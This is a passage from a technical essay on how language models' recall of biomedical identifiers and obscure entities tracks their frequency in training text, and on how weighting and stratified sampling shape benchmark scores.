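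Google's page counts are also only a proxy for counts in the training text. As a check, Bombieri and colleagues counted Gene Ontology pairs in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers that supplied some of the training text for Pythia, an open model. Pythia's accuracy also rose with these counts, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across groups.

A model might fail on a rare code because it never stored the code or because the question didn't prompt the model to recall it. Bombieri and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5. They picked 20 random terms from each frequency group and asked for each code at eleven levels of randomness and in five languages. For the least frequent group of Gene Ontology terms, no attempt produced a correct code. The sample is small, but the result suggests that these codes were missing from the model rather than hard to retrieve.

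### Counting the identifier rather than the term

The web searches counted pages with both a term and its code, so they could not show which of the two was scarce. Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, counted terms and codes separately in PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical papers. They asked GPT-4 for the codes of 18,800 HPO terms and 1,839 Gene Ontology terms for places in the cell. For nearly 4,000 well-studied human proteins, they asked for the gene symbol and the accession number, an arbitrary code in the protein database UniProt.

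| Identifier requested | Average count of the identifier | Average count of the term | GPT-4 correct | Correlation with identifier count | Correlation with term count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO code | 1 | 22,255 | 8% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Gene Ontology code | 17 | 72,887 | 33% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| UniProt accession number | 29 | 19,016 | 46% | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Gene symbol | 11,366 | 19,026 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

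For the three arbitrary codes, how often the identifier appeared predicted success much better than how often the term appeared. Many papers mention tremor, but very few print its HPO code, HP:0001337, so a model can know a lot about tremor and still fail to give the code. The same is probably true of variants and their rsIDs.

Do and colleagues' correlations of about 0.3 are far below Bombieri and colleagues' 0.98, but the two studies do not conflict. The lower correlations are over single terms, each of which the model got either right or wrong, so they reflect all the variation that group averages hide.

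A model can also learn codes from sources other than papers. Do and colleagues used the counts to pick out the 462 HPO terms that GPT-4 was most likely to get right, and it gave the correct code for 57% of them. It was correct for only 7% of the other 18,338 terms, but that group is so large that more than four-fifths of all the correct codes came from it. GPT-4 may have learned many of those codes outside the papers, for example from the web pages of disease databases.

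Hier and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by adding the number of times curators had used each term. They questioned GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3.1 405B about 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for places in the cell, and compared nine possible predictors of success. Measures of exposure to the identifier, including curators' use of the term, were the strongest. The term's length and its depth in the hierarchy mattered little. In the ontology deserts, the models gave the right code for only 0.3% of HPO terms and 0.4% of Gene Ontology terms. GPT-4o scored 8.8% on the whole HPO, which implies about 15% on the terms that curators had used.

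Models also did better on HPO codes that start with three zeros, a result that has less to do with exposure. Hier and colleagues found this even after controlling for the other predictors, and they suggest that these codes split into more predictable tokens. Low-numbered codes may also belong to older terms, which have had longer to spread through the literature in ways the counts miss.

The choice of frame affected these scores as much as it affected the ICD-10 result. In *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025), GPT-4o scored 35.6% on the shorter list of 1,839 Gene Ontology terms and 17.8% on the list of 4,023. The numbers of correct codes were close, at about 650 and 720, so the longer list roughly halved the score mainly by adding terms whose codes the model did not know.

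Pericharla and colleagues also reversed the question, giving GPT-4o the code and asking for the term. Its accuracy fell from 35.6% to 18.4% on the Gene Ontology and from 8.8% to 0.2% on the HPO. They suggest that the model learns to predict the code from the term but not the reverse, because papers usually print the term first. Questions about variants often start with the rsID, as in GeneTuring, and this may be the harder direction.

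### Identifiers that resemble words

For gene symbols, by contrast, GPT-4's accuracy did not depend on how often the symbol appeared in papers. It gave the right symbol for 95% of the proteins. Do and colleagues attribute this partly to the way people form gene symbols. NEFL, for example, comes from "neurofilament light chain". Biologists also use the symbols as words in ordinary sentences.

Frequency could explain much of the result too. Even the rarest symbols in the test appeared in the archive more than 100 times on average, so perhaps every symbol was already common enough that more exposure made no difference. Do and colleagues chose the roughly 4,000 human proteins with the most annotations and left out about 16,000 others, so their test contains few very obscure symbols.

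Pericharla and colleagues separated the two explanations by giving a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, extra training on 200 pairs of terms and identifiers from each vocabulary. Each pair appeared in five different phrasings, and the training went through the whole set twenty times. They then compared the model's answers before and after the training, both on the training pairs and on pairs that had been left out.

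For the Gene Ontology, training changed the model's answers from wrong to right on 77% of the training terms. On terms outside the training set, only 0.7% changed from wrong to right, while 1.8% changed from right to wrong. Learning some arbitrary codes evidently does not help the model with others. When the question instead supplied a gene symbol and asked for the protein, 13.9% of the answers outside the training set changed from wrong to right and 6.0% from right to wrong. This net gain of about 8 percentage points fits the idea that symbols carry clues to their meaning. It also means that some correct answers about gene symbols come from inference, so the guess rate is higher than for arbitrary codes.

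### Genes with much and little research

Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, looked for the same pattern across genes. They built more than 540,000 questions about over 190,000 human genes and tested 27 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 2,710 of these questions. They compared well-studied genes with genes whose names start with "LOC", which are provisional names for predicted genes that do not yet have a standard symbol. Few papers mention these genes.

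The models did substantially better on genes with standard symbols on all three types of multiple-choice question in this comparison. This supports the suspicion that obscure genes pulled down ChatGPT's score in GeneTuring. But Huang and colleagues point out that a standard symbol often gives a clue to the answer, while a LOC name gives almost none, so their comparison mixes the effect of exposure with the effect of word-like names. Comparing well-studied and little-studied genes that all have standard symbols would reduce this problem.

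Models with extra training on biomedical text had no consistent advantage. On questions about a gene's chromosome, BioMistral-7B scored 15.8% and the general model Mistral-7B scored 17.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because papers and clinical notes contain few of the detailed facts that gene databases record.

### Does exposure cause recall?

Most of this evidence is correlational. Bombieri and colleagues report a "Granger causality" test, but it only checks whether one ordered series of numbers helps predict another. *NanoKnow* (2026), which uses a small model whose training text is fully known, reports that closed-book accuracy more than doubled between rare and frequent answers. But the questions it compares differ in more than frequency. Questions about obscure facts might be harder for some other reason, such as longer names or more complicated wording.

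Kandpal and colleagues tested this alternative with human annotators, who were given the relevant Wikipedia text. The annotators agreed on the answers most often when the facts were rare, so the rare questions were not harder in themselves. The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection, chose 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every document that contained both the question's entity and the answer's entity, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that had originally had many such documents. The difference was small on questions with few, since the original model had rarely answered them correctly anyway.

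The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, which does not correct for this difference. Still, a slight overall decline is unlikely to explain a large drop on well-documented facts.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, including some from PopQA, into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They chose at random how often each text would appear, from never to 256 times, to rule out that the frequent texts were simply easier to learn. The models memorised a text better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the whole training set. The same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion.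 Models could also forget texts that stopped appearing partway through training.

Exposure is a cause of recall, but the number of mentions alone does not determine what a model will store. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a very small model of 70 million parameters was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still learned almost none. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30%.

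Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. Training rewards a model for predicting its text well on average, so a small model improves more by learning common patterns of language than by storing facts that rarely come up. When the researchers dropped some of the biographies at random, so that the rest appeared more often, models memorised more people in total. The threshold falls as models grow, and these figures do not apply to models of GPT-4's size. But the result gives a reason to doubt that a model would learn most of the entries in a huge database if a complete copy were added to its training text.

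How a text refers to an entity also matters. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a 1-billion-parameter model learned and forgot during training, and frequency alone did not explain the pattern. The model was more accurate when the text had used the entities' explicit names. A paper that gives an rsID once and then writes "the variant" nineteen more times may therefore count as one useful mention rather than twenty.

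Models can store far more facts when trained on them directly than they pick up from ordinary text. When He and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on their 46 million Wikidata statements, it scored 81.6% on a random sample of them, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Facts about rare entities remained harder, even though the training repeated statements that were difficult for the model. dbSNP is a much larger task, with 24 times as many rsIDs as this experiment had statements.

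None of these experiments removed or added text about genetic variants during pretraining. The closest evidence is Lu and Cosgun's experiment, in which extra training taught GPT-4 most of the rsIDs in a small set. It does not show how many of those links would remain after months of further training on other text.

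## How much does the score depend on how the entries are weighted?

Models usually do better on entities that people write about often, so a model's score for a whole pool depends on how much weight those entities get.

### The weighting formula

Suppose a test maker has divided a pool into strata and measured a model's accuracy in each one. To get the overall score, the test maker multiplies each stratum's accuracy by its weight and adds up the results:

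overall score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a₁ is the accuracy in the first stratum, w₁ is that stratum's weight, and k is the number of strata. The weights add up to 1.

Pool-wide accuracy, use-weighted accuracy and a plain average of the strata can all be calculated from the same measured accuracies, and they differ only in the weights. Pool-wide accuracy weights each stratum by its share of the entities, while use-weighted accuracy weights it by its share of the questions people ask. A plain average gives each of the k strata a weight of 1/k.

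A stratum can add at most its own weight to the score. A model that answered correctly about every dbSNP variant LitVar 2.0 found in the literature, and about no others, would therefore have an accuracy below 1.4% across the whole pool.

A similar pattern of knowledge can produce a respectable score under other weights. On Lu and Cosgun's coordinate questions, GPT-4o scored 68% for the ten famous genes but below 2% for random ClinVar variants. If half of people's questions were about variants in those ten genes and the rest were spread evenly over ClinVar, GPT-4o's use-weighted accuracy would be about 35%. The one-half share is invented, but the example shows how much the score depends on what people ask.

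### GPT-4 on films

Head-to-Tail, a 2023 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, gives enough detail for a full calculation. Its film questions come from IMDb, whose titles include short films and television series. The benchmark measures a title's popularity by the number of user votes it has received, favourable or not.

The researchers illustrate the division into thirds with twelve entities. A has a popularity score of 8, B has 4, C and D have 2 each, and the other eight have 1 each, for a total of 24. Each third holds 8 points, so the head is A alone, the torso is B, C and D, and the tail is the other eight entities.

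IMDb is far more lopsided, with 767 head, 4,113 torso and 7.5 million tail titles. Sun and colleagues drew entities at random within each group and wrote the same number of questions about each, roughly 1,000 per group for film. They told the models to answer briefly and to say "unsure" if they did not know. ChatGPT marked the answers, and its marks agreed with human judgement on 98% of a sample of 840.

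GPT-4 answered 59.3% of the head questions correctly, 55.0% of the torso questions and 10.9% of the tail questions. Weighting the three groups equally gives a score of (59.3 + 55.0 + 10.9) / 3 = 41.7%. If each title counts equally instead, the head has a weight of 0.01%, the torso 0.05% and the tail 99.94%, and the score is 10.9%. The 4,880 most popular titles contribute less than 0.04 percentage points to that score.

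The table shows the same calculation for all four subject areas, in per cent. The last column uses the number of titles for films and the number of articles for academic work.

| Questions about | Head | Torso | Tail | Equal weights | Weights by number of entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 | 41.7 | 10.9 |
| Books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 | 21.3 | 17.4 |
| Academic work | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
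| General topics | 47.6 | 36.5 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 29.0 |

The choice of weights matters much less for general topics than for films, because GPT-4's accuracy on general topics falls less steeply from head to tail and the tail holds only 83% of the entities. The general questions come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues ranked its entities by the number of facts recorded about each. They observe that such counts produce larger torsos and smaller tails than votes do. Part of the difference between films and general topics may therefore come from how popularity was measured rather than from the subjects.

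Combining the four areas into one score requires another set of weights, and the same GPT-4 answers give different scores under different weights. The published overall score, 30.9%, weights each area by its number of questions, and half of the questions are about general topics. Weighting the four areas equally would give 27.5%. Counting every entity in every source equally would give only about 5%, because about 260 million of the 287 million entities are academic articles.

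### Why equal weights roughly match people's interests

The head, torso and tail groups of films each hold a third of the votes. If people asked about titles in proportion to votes, each group would get a third of the questions, and the equal-weight score of 41.7% would be close to GPT-4's use-weighted accuracy. The two would not match exactly, because titles within each group were drawn without regard to popularity.

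In the twelve-entity example, suppose a model knows A, B, C and one of the eight tail entities. Its accuracy is 100% in the head, 67% in the torso and 12.5% in the tail, and the equal-weight average of the three is 59.7%. But the four entities it knows have 15 of the 24 popularity points, or 62.5%. The average is lower because B is twice as popular as C or D but has the same chance of being selected.

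The film tail is much more varied than this. It runs from titles with hardly any votes to titles just below the torso, and a uniform random draw will mostly pick titles near the bottom. People who ask about tail films probably ask more often about those near the top, where GPT-4 is likely to do better. Even within the head, GPT-4 scored 63.5% on the most popular tenth of the film questions and 59.3% on all of them. So 41.7% is probably an underestimate of how well GPT-4 does on the tail films people ask about.

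The 41.7% score on the film questions covers people, such as actors and crew, as well as titles. Sun and colleagues ranked people separately, by the votes for the titles they are known for, and the head contains 34,903 people. If each person in IMDb counted equally, the same three accuracies would give a score of 11.7%.

Votes may also be a poor guide to what people ask. GPT-4's accuracy was nearly the same in the head and torso, so its score depends mostly on the share of questions about the tail. It would score 52.5% if a tenth of the questions were about the tail and 34.0% if half were, with the rest split evenly between the head and torso.

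People also ask about some attributes more than others, but Head-to-Tail has the same number of questions for each template within a subject area. When Sun and colleagues kept only the attributes that users are more likely to ask about, GPT-4's score rose only from 41.7% to 43.8% on films, but from 21.3% to 39.1% on books. For books, the choice of attributes changed the score much more than the choice between equal weights and weights by number of entities.

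### Groups of equal size

Test makers can also divide a popularity ranking into groups with equal numbers of entities. The average accuracy over these groups equals the accuracy over the whole pool. Head-to-Tail uses groups with equal total popularity, and an average over those is closer to use-weighted accuracy. Two benchmarks that report an "average over popularity groups" may therefore measure different things.

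The size of the groups also affects how large the gap between head and tail appears. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, divided into ten groups (deciles) by page views. They asked each question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English, and labelled a fact unknown in a language if fewer than a quarter of the valid answers in that language were right. When they asked Google's Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, 91% of facts were unknown in the least popular decile and 82% in the most popular. For all five models, at least 58% of facts were unknown in every decile.

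Accuracy could rise steeply among the most popular entries even though Aijaz and colleagues found only a small gap between deciles and concluded that popularity barely helps. A decile is broad enough to hide such a rise. The most popular tenth of IMDb would hold about 754,000 titles, more than 99% of which belong to the tail in Head-to-Tail. Averaging over all of them would largely hide GPT-4's good results on the few thousand famous ones. The top decile of Arabic Wikipedia may similarly combine a few well-known subjects with many that seldom appear in training text.

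### How many of the known entries are obscure?

If the film accuracies in Head-to-Tail held for one question about every title in IMDb, GPT-4 would answer correctly for about 455 titles in the head, 2,260 in the torso and 820,000 in the tail. The tail figure would be about a thousand times the number of titles in the whole head. Most of the film questions GPT-4 can answer correctly may therefore be about titles that few people have heard of, even though it fails on nearly nine out of ten of those titles.

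Guesses weaken this inference. One question asks for the profession of Tj Singh, known for the film *John Carter*. GPT-4 answered "actor", but the right answer was visual effects. The same guess would be right for many obscure people in IMDb.

The results of LLaMA 13B, a small, weaker open model, give a rough idea of how often such guesses succeed. It attempted 97% of the film questions about the tail, and about one in twenty of its attempts was right. GPT-4 attempted only 26%. If all its attempts had been guesses with the same success rate, it would have scored about 1.3% rather than 10.9%. However, GPT-4 may be better at guessing, and it may have attempted mainly the questions whose answers were easy to guess.

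GPT-4 would know more titles in the tail than in the head and torso combined unless almost all of its correct tail answers were guesses. Even if 99% of them were, it would still know about 8,200 tail titles, three times its total for the head and torso. But 8,200 titles are only 0.1% of the tail, equivalent to about one of the roughly 1,000 questions in the sample. That sample is too small to distinguish such a low rate of real knowledge from none.

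Test makers can also look for obscure knowledge by letting a model choose the subjects. *LLMpedia* (2026) examines 1,000 random articles from a collection of about a million written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Wikipedia covered only 567 of the subjects. A web search found usable evidence for 311 of the other 433. That evidence confirmed 57.6% of the claims, contradicted 0.6%, and could not settle the rest. A subject without a Wikipedia article is not always obscure, and the model may have invented some of the 122 subjects without usable evidence. Still, the result suggests that a model can hold true information about hundreds of thousands of subjects that no sample of Wikipedia titles would include.

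Progress also looks different when it is measured in number of facts rather than percentages. In the Arabic test, a model "knew" a fact if at least three-quarters of its valid answers about that fact were right. When asked in Arabic, Gemma-4-31B knew 12.9% of the facts and the smaller 12B version knew 6.5%. Both scores are low, but the difference is about 50,000 facts.

### Rankings that change with the weights

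A model that does better than another in every stratum ranks higher under any weights, but if each model leads in some strata, their order depends on the weights. Sun and colleagues' film results include such a case, shown here in per cent.

| Model | Head | Torso | Tail | Equal weights | Weights by number of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 | 41.7 | 10.9 |
| ChatGPT | 51.3 | 46.4 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 6.4 |
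| Llama 2 70B | 39.2 | 33.9 | 10.7 | 27.9 | 10.7 |

ChatGPT beats Meta's Llama 2 by about seven points when the head, torso and tail have equal weight, but loses by about four when every title counts equally. Llama 2 takes the lead once the tail has more than about 74% of the weight, if the head and torso split the rest evenly. Weighting by number of titles also reduces GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 from 14 points to 0.2, which is far too small to be meaningful with about 1,000 tail questions.

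Llama 2 scored higher than ChatGPT on the tail questions about films, but much of that lead may come from guessing more often, so it does not necessarily know more about obscure films. It attempted 56% of the questions and got 19% of those right, while ChatGPT attempted only 18% and got 35% of those right. A score that subtracted marks for wrong answers would put ChatGPT ahead on these questions.

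A similar reversal appears among newer models. Giordano and Razniewski divided their random Wikipedia entities into three popularity groups by number of Wikidata statements, with each group much larger than the next more popular one, and tested 200 entities from each. They measured recall, the share of expected facts that a model supplied. From the least to the most popular group, recall was 24.2%, 28.5% and 38.7% for GPT-5.4, and 26.4%, 27.7% and 36.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead when the three groups count equally. DeepSeek V3.2 leads when every entity counts equally, if each group is at least twice as large as the next more popular one.

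The differences are small enough that another sample might reverse them. Wrong statements also don't lower recall. In the least popular group, 75.7% of GPT-5.4's statements were correct, compared with 51.2% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Many readers would therefore prefer GPT-5.4's answers despite its lower recall.

Giving the tail most of the weight can also produce rankings that make little sense. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of difficulty and weighted the tiers equally. Grok-3, a large model from xAI, scored 76.8% overall, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 70.3%. In the hardest tier, Grok-3 scored 12% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 19%. SmolLM2-360M, which has only 362 million parameters, scored 28.4% overall but 18% in the hardest tier. If that tier had nearly all the weight, as the tail does in a pool of films, SmolLM2-360M would rank above Grok-3.

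It is very unlikely that such a small model knows more rare facts than Grok-3. Li attributes part of the scores in this tier to lucky or partly informed guesses. Half of the tier's original 200 questions ask for a computer scientist's field of research and one piece of evidence, such as a paper. A model can get half a mark by guessing the right field without giving evidence. Li also found nine questions that were too easy for the tier.

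Models that decline to answer when unsure lose most in the harder tiers. Li's main score gives no points for either a refusal or a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Giving difficult questions more weight would therefore tend to favour models that guess over models that decline, even if both know the same facts.

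### Has the gap between head and tail narrowed?

Average scores on Head-to-Tail have risen since 2023. *ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,200 questions from the benchmark. The model scored 44.8% on films and 52.0% on general topics, compared with 27.9% and 7.5% for Llama 2 70B. It also beat GPT-4's scores from 2023. Some of the improvement on general topics came from answering more often, since Llama 2 had declined about two-thirds of those questions and Llama 3.1 declined 22%. The 2023 and 2025 studies used different numbers of questions, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

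Progress in any of the three groups can raise the average, so these totals do not show whether the gap narrowed. Another part of the study suggests that the tail was still the weakest. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 to say it was unsure about questions it had answered wrongly. Afterwards, it declined to answer most often on tail entities and least often on head entities.

Li's results show more clearly where newer models have improved. Leading models already answer nearly everything in the easiest tiers correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 75.8% overall, and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. About half of that gain came from the sixth tier, where the score rose from 43.9% to 67.4%. In the seventh tier, the best models scored only about 22–28%.

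Larger models have so far gained most in the middle tiers. Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the seventh. As models grow, the gap between easy and middling questions therefore closes, while the gap between middling and very hard questions widens. Whether the gap between head and tail appears to close or widen depends on where a test maker draws the line between them.

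Li collected questions with different levels of popularity in mind, but assigned them to tiers by which of six reference models could answer them, so the tiers are not strictly popularity strata. The easiest tier contains questions that a model with half a billion parameters got right, and the hardest contains questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could not answer. Assigning tiers this way produces some decline in accuracy from one tier to the next. Nobody knows how many facts in the world belong to each tier, so the results cannot be converted into an accuracy for the whole pool.

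Giordano and Razniewski's groups do follow popularity, and GPT-5.4's recall was 1.6 times as high in the most popular group as in the least popular one. In Head-to-Tail, GPT-4's accuracy was 1.7 times as high in the head as in the tail on general topics, and 5.4 times as high on films. The two tests are too different to measure a trend. But popularity still makes a clear difference for a model from 2026, even though Giordano and Razniewski included only subjects with substantial Wikipedia articles.

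## How should a stratified test be drawn, and how large must it be?

To measure how a model does on both famous and obscure entries, a test maker has to decide how many questions each group gets. A simple random sample from a very large pool leaves the split to chance, and almost every question is about an obscure entry.

### What 100 random questions can miss

Suppose a model knows 100,000 famous variants in a pool of a billion and nothing about the others. It knows one variant in 10,000, so a random test of 100 questions will include on average 0.01 variants that it knows. The model will score zero on about 99 of every 100 such tests.

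A model that scores zero may still know a good deal. If its true accuracy is p, the chance that it gets n questions wrong in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without a complication.

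If a model answers none of 100 questions correctly, the upper limit on the share of variants it knows is about 3%, or 30 million in a pool of a billion. ChatGPT got none right on GeneTuring's gene question, but that test covered only 50 variants, so the upper limit is about 6%. Lowering the limit to 100,000 variants in a billion would take 30,000 questions with no correct answers.

The rule also applies to errors in a test's answer key. Aijaz and colleagues checked 1,500 of their answers against the source articles and found none that the evidence contradicted, which gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the error rate. Across all 791,060 facts, that would still allow about 1,600 wrong answers.

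An upper limit is not a best estimate, and using it as a cautious one can backfire in later calculations, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They recommend combining the data with whatever else is known. For variants, other evidence may be more informative than 100 questions. LitVar 2.0 found about 15 million variants in the literature. If a model knows hardly any variants that no paper mentions, it knows fewer than about 15 million, which is half the test's upper limit. This assumption could be wrong, because models also train on web pages that copy database records.

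### The standard error

When a model gets some answers right and some wrong, the standard error shows how far a random sample's score typically lies from the accuracy for the whole pool:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the true figure. For an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

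The formula does not include the size of the pool, so as long as the sample is a small part of the pool, 1,000 random questions measure accuracy as precisely for a billion variants as for a million. But the same percentage error corresponds to many more entries in the larger pool. If a model's accuracy is 1%, a sample of 1,000 will usually give a score between 0.4% and 1.6%. For a billion variants, that range is 4 million to 16 million correct answers.

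### Dividing 1,000 questions among three groups

A stratified test takes a separate random sample from each stratum and combines the scores using the weighting formula from the previous section. A stratum with weight w, accuracy a and n questions adds w²a(1 − a)/n to the variance of the overall score. The standard error is the square root of the total variance.

For a fixed total number of questions, the estimate of a given overall score is most precise when the number in each stratum, n, is proportional to w√(a(1 − a)), where w is the stratum's weight in the score and a is the model's accuracy on it. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule, called Neyman allocation, to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) includes a short derivation. Adding one question to a stratum lowers the variance of the estimate by about w²a(1 − a)/n². Moving questions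 to strata where this reduction is larger therefore improves the estimate until the reduction is the same everywhere, which happens when n is proportional to w√(a(1 − a)).

Take an invented pool of one million entries. The model is right about 90% of the 1,000 famous entries, 20% of the 99,000 middling ones and 1% of the 900,000 obscure ones. Its pool-wide accuracy is

0.001 × 90% + 0.099 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.97%

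The table compares four ways of using 1,000 questions. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Allocation | Famous | Middling | Obscure | Standard error, whole pool | Standard error, famous group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 1 | about 99 | about 900 | 0.54 | often no data |
| Proportional to group size | 1 | 99 | 900 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Neyman | 2 | 306 | 692 | 0.41 | 21 |
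| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.54 | 1.6 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for the whole pool. A simple random sample would need about 1,720 questions to match it. But Neyman allocation includes only two questions about famous entries, so the score for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that knew half of the famous entries would get both questions right a quarter of the time.

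This allocation suits the formula's purpose, which is to estimate pool-wide accuracy. If the model got every famous entry wrong, that accuracy would fall by only 0.09 points, much less than the standard error, so questions about famous entries would barely improve the estimate.

Equal allocation is a good compromise here. It estimates pool-wide accuracy as precisely as a simple random sample and measures accuracy on the famous entries to within about 3 points.

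The best allocation depends on what the test maker wants to estimate. Suppose that 60% of people's questions are about famous entries, 30% about middling ones and 10% about obscure ones, spread evenly within each group. The same model's use-weighted accuracy is then 60.1%, and Neyman allocation for estimating it assigns 581, 387 and 32 questions to the three groups.

A test that reports each group's accuracy separately needs a large enough sample from each group. About 385 questions per group are enough to measure any accuracy to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. That margin is too wide for the obscure group, where accuracy is only 1%. Measuring it to within half a point would take about 1,500 questions.

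### Allocating questions before the accuracies are known

Neyman allocation depends on the accuracies that the test is supposed to measure. A small pilot test can estimate them, but the estimates can be misleading. If the model answers correctly for 1% of obscure entries, a pilot that samples 20 of them will produce no correct answers 82% of the time. The estimated variability is then zero, and the formula assigns no further questions to a group that makes up nine-tenths of the pool.

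*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result that such errors can make the estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. Setting a minimum number of questions for every stratum prevents the worst failures. It is also possible to adjust the allocation as answers come in. *TS-Neyman* draws plausible values for each stratum's variability from the results so far and uses them to choose the next question.

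Proportional allocation gives each stratum questions in proportion to its share of the pool and needs no pilot. A theorem in *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) shows that this gives a lower variance than simple random sampling. The gain depends on how much accuracy differs between strata, and there is none if accuracy is the same in all of them.

A weaker model can also replace a pilot. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan a test of a 9-billion-parameter one on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam. The mean squared error, which combines variance and bias, was 83.7% of the error from uniform random sampling, compared with 91.4% for proportional allocation and 90.9% for equal allocation. In the invented pool above, Neyman allocation reduces the variance to 58%. The gain there is larger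 because the groups differ so much in size and accuracy, as popularity strata often do.

### Choosing a popularity measure

A popularity measure is useful for stratifying if it separates the entries a model knows from those it doesn't. Li compared several measures with the results of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the seven-tier test from the previous section. For 345 computer scientists, citations had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the share of models that recognised the person. Citations and the h-index, another measure of academic influence, together explained only about 35% of the variation.

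No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, but many with more than 10,000 were below 25%. Researchers connected with a widely used piece of software were recognized much more often than expected from their citation counts, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names.

Page views worked better for places and institutions. In a subset of 78 questions, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with recognition. Across all 557 questions, the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the subject had a correlation of 0.50 with recognition. In the subset, the number of editions added almost nothing once Li accounted for page views.

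Aijaz and colleagues found page views much less useful for Arabic subjects. Given one fact that a model knew and one that it didn't, a classifier using only popularity would pick the known fact at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two results are closer than they seem, because Li averaged recognition over many models, which removes much of the noise in any one model's answers.

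A well-known entity can still have obscure facts, as Kandpal and colleagues found. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few mention when it opened. Among Li's subjects with articles in at least 16 languages, models answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding years. For subjects with at most five articles, the figures were 30% and 26%. A test with several question templates should therefore report results by template as well as by popularity.

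Names can also make counts wrong. Li found that some highly cited researchers whom models failed to recognise had been credited with the citations of people with the same name. Conversely, one variant can have several names, so a count of papers that print "rs34637584" would miss those that use only "G2019S". If the test is about the variant in general, the count should cover all its names. If the question gives only the rsID, a count of the rsID is likely to be a better predictor, as it was for the codes that Do and colleagues tested.

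### Where to cut the ranking

Boundaries between strata are most useful where accuracy changes. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models' recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve. Recall is near zero for rare topics, rises steadily over a middle range and levels off for common ones. The curve depends on the logarithms of the model's size and the topic's frequency, and it explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. Dividing either flat end of the curve adds little information, because the resulting strata have nearly the same accuracy.

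The steep part of the curve moves towards rarer topics as models grow. Strata that suit a small model may therefore put the whole steep part of a large model's curve into the rarest stratum. A test meant to last for several generations of models needs narrower strata among the rarest topics than its first results would justify.

*Learning to Sample* (2019) explains that the most efficient cuts also depend on how the test maker divides the questions among the strata. With proportional allocation, the aim is to make each stratum as uniform as possible. The calculation is harder with Neyman allocation, because the cuts and the sample sizes affect each other.

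Round boundaries make a published test easier to understand and reuse. Variants could be grouped by the number of papers that mention them: none, 1–9, 10–99, and 100 or more. By LitVar's count, the group with no papers would contain more than 98% of dbSNP. Another criterion, such as whether ClinVar includes the variant, could divide that group further. The test maker should fix the boundaries before seeing any results, because it is easy to find ones afterwards that exaggerate a difference.

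### Many questions about few entities

The formulas above assume that each question is a separate draw. Many tests instead include several questions about each entity. For example, ChatTogoVar's 1,500 questions cover only 30 variants. A model that assigns a variant to the wrong gene is likely to get many of the other questions about that variant wrong too.

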